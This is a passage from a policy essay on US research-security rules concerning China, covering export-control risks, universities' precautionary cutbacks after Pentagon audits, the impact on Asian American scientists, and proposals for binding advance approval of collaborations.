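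Review before publication also carries a legal risk. Research loses its exemption from export controls if the researchers accept security limits on what they may publish. A team might therefore need a licence for its own foreign students if a reviewer could insist on cuts, though perhaps not if the reviewer could only suggest them. The institute's proposal would need to settle this point before any university could safely join.

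### Caution beyond the rules

A narrow rule protects lawful collaboration only if people trust it. Jia and colleagues found that the NIH investigations affected far more scientists than the government investigated. The Pentagon's audits had a similar effect on institutions. Some of the 80 or so actions were "precautionary" and ended relationships with organisations that were not on the list.

Officials encouraged this caution. The Pentagon publicly praised seven universities, including Virginia Tech, for doing more than it required. It also warned that it could withhold money from institutions that fell short. Together, the praise and the warning give universities strong reason to extend their caution well beyond the 130 names on the list.

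The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) told Congress that the SAFE Research Act would harm Asian American scientists in particular and weaken the country's supply of talent. The committee replies to such complaints that Beijing deliberately recruits people of Chinese descent and that the United States investigates conduct, not ancestry. The Chinese directives it cites support the first claim, but that does little to reassure scientists who have done nothing wrong and know that their surnames make an inquiry more likely.

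Binding approval in advance would help more than another set of guidelines. If an agency approved a project in writing and promised not to penalise it under later rules, a cautious administrator could rely on that. The Quincy Institute's register could serve this purpose, although it would also give any future investigator a complete list of Americans who work with China. An agency's promise also could not bind Congress, and many of the collaborations in *Fox in the Henhouse* were legal when the researchers took part in them.
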